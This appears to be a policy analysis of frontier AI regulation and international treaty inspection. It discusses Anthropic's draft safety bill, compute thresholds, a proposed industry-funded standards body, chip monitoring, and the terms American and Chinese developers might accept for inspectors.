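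Anthropic said its draft AI safety bill represented the proposals in its framework. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because newer ideas were not ready to be put into legal text. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the draft was still a bad opening offer. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim says he thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

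Of the bill's provisions, the thresholds least fit the charge of self-interest. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft kept the threshold of 10^25 operations and a $500 million revenue test, so it would cover Anthropic and exempt many smaller competitors. The main rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model by a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. The hypothetical developer would pass the lower threshold in about six days of training and the higher one in 58.

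A treaty shouldn't copy the revenue test, because a military laboratory may have no revenue and a state could split its spending among several institutes. It also shouldn't adopt the framework's secrecy over cost and size without exceptions, since inspectors checking a limit on computing might need that information.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the government supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

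Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this a reasonable answer to a real problem but want several changes. AI companies should not fund the writing of safety standards, though they could fund shared testing equipment. They should also commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one. Because the body would have early access to every frontier model, Nguyen and colleagues expect it to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They also doubt that allies would accept standards from an American body funded by industry, and China would have even more reason to refuse.

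**Smaller laboratories' complaints.** In early August the White House described its voluntary review to a few large companies but declined to publish the rules. Smaller and open-weight developers told Nolan that such reviews could favour closed models. The review appears to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers some work. But customers might prefer a closed model with the government's approval, and some companies didn't know whether they could submit an open-weight one. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked Trump to publish the rules.

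Secret rules are a particular problem for trade secrets. A small developer can't judge the risk of handing over its model without knowing who will have access, how long they will keep the model and what they may tell others. The government can publish those terms and still keep the list of dangerous test questions secret.

**Chip makers.** In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected security risks in the H20, a chip it made for China. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that data-centre operators could use to monitor their own chips, including the chips' location. Nvidia thus accepts monitoring that its customers control, but a treaty would need monitoring that they can't switch off.

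CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* considers whether a Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would damage trust in American technology by requiring security features, such as regular location checks, on exported AI chips. The concern is realistic, because a buyer can't easily tell a location check from a means of spying, though it also serves Nvidia's commercial interests. Devices that both sides of a treaty had inspected might suit chip makers better than features that one government had ordered.

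### What companies have said about international inspection

American developers have been much clearer about cooperation in general than about inspectors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It explains that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, but they signed as employees and did not commit their companies to anything.

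OpenAI called in September for the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI (The News International, *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts*, 2026). Altman then told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). OpenAI can support common standards without agreeing to let foreign inspectors check whether it follows them.

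Amodei has described a deal in more detail. His September plan had three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is legally difficult because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.

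In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei supports coordinating with China on safety but wants to keep export controls, and he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also proposes an American law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If a treaty adopted that idea, inspectors would have to examine research as well as chips, which would expose more of Anthropic's methods than a limit on computing would.

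No leading American developer appears to have said publicly whether it would admit inspectors from an international body or a Chinese government agency. Negotiators shouldn't assume that companies that support outside evaluators would also accept treaty inspectors. A company would have far less control over a treaty inspector, who might also have to report to a rival's government.

Companies may stay silent about inspection because they have no proposal to respond to. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) contrasts the two chief executives' appeals with Trump's rejection of a global approach. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the US and Chinese governments moving further apart. A company that volunteered for inspection now would annoy some politicians and customers without obliging any rival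 to accept inspection too.

### Chinese developers and the state

China's leading developers don't appear to have taken a public position on treaty inspection either. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 through a government-backed industry association. The commitments cover areas such as safety testing and data protection but don't provide for foreign inspectors.

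A Chinese company has less freedom than an American one to oppose its government. State-linked funds hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, which give the state influence out of proportion to its investment. If China joined a treaty, it could order companies to admit inspectors, so their consent would matter less than an American company's. State influence also makes it harder for an inspector to tell whether a company is protecting its own secret or the state's.

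The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so they would lose less than Anthropic if inspectors leaked the weights of a released model. Their methods and customers' data would still need protection. Inspectors might also find training data copied from an American model or, by recording serial numbers, chips that a company had obtained despite American export controls. A company with such chips might resist a chip count even if it was respecting the treaty's limit.

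Legal access to better chips could make inspection worthwhile for Chinese developers. American export licences require sellers to identify the eventual users and prevent unauthorised remote access, but checking how buyers in China use the chips is very difficult, according to the Institute for Security + Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Treaty inspectors could provide some evidence of how the chips are used, and the United States could allow more sales in return, which would benefit Nvidia and Chinese developers. Anthropic would probably object, because it wants export controls tightened.

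The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that verification could help countries share AI technology and its benefits more evenly. This would appeal to followers outside both countries, which might accept inspectors in exchange for computing capacity they couldn't otherwise buy.

### Terms companies might accept

Pilot inspections would replace some guesses about leaks with evidence. The first could use an old model and made-up customer files. Later ones could use a current model while the company's own security staff try to steal the weights. The company could stop a pilot if a secret leaked, but the two governments should agree beforehand what result would be good enough to start real inspections. Otherwise a company could keep delaying them by asking for another pilot every year.

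**Cost sharing** would help smaller developers most. In the earlier example, the leader and the follower each spent $10.5 million on staff, lawyers and secure space. If they split the $21 million total in proportion to their chip counts, each would pay about $382 per chip. The leader would still gain about $12 million a year, and the follower would gain $1.2 million instead of losing $7.3 million. Governments could pay part of the bill, since the public would benefit too.

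Reciprocal timing would keep one country's companies from exposing their secrets before the other's did. American and Chinese inspections could start on the same day, cover the same number of chips and become more intrusive only after both sides had completed the previous stage. Reviews before release should have the same deadline everywhere, because a 30-day delay does much less damage to a developer if its competitors have to wait too.

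Compensation would let a company tolerate more risk. If it could reliably recover half of its $800 million loss from a leak, inspection would be worthwhile up to a 9.2% chance of a leak instead of 4.6%.

Giving companies **a seat in drafting the treaty, but no veto,** would let them point out dangerous clauses and suggest better ones while governments made the decisions. Cloud providers, open-weight developers and smaller laboratories should have seats alongside the leading developers, because a rule that suits one company may ruin another. Negotiators should publish each company's proposals, with any genuine trade secrets removed, and explain in writing why they accepted or rejected them.
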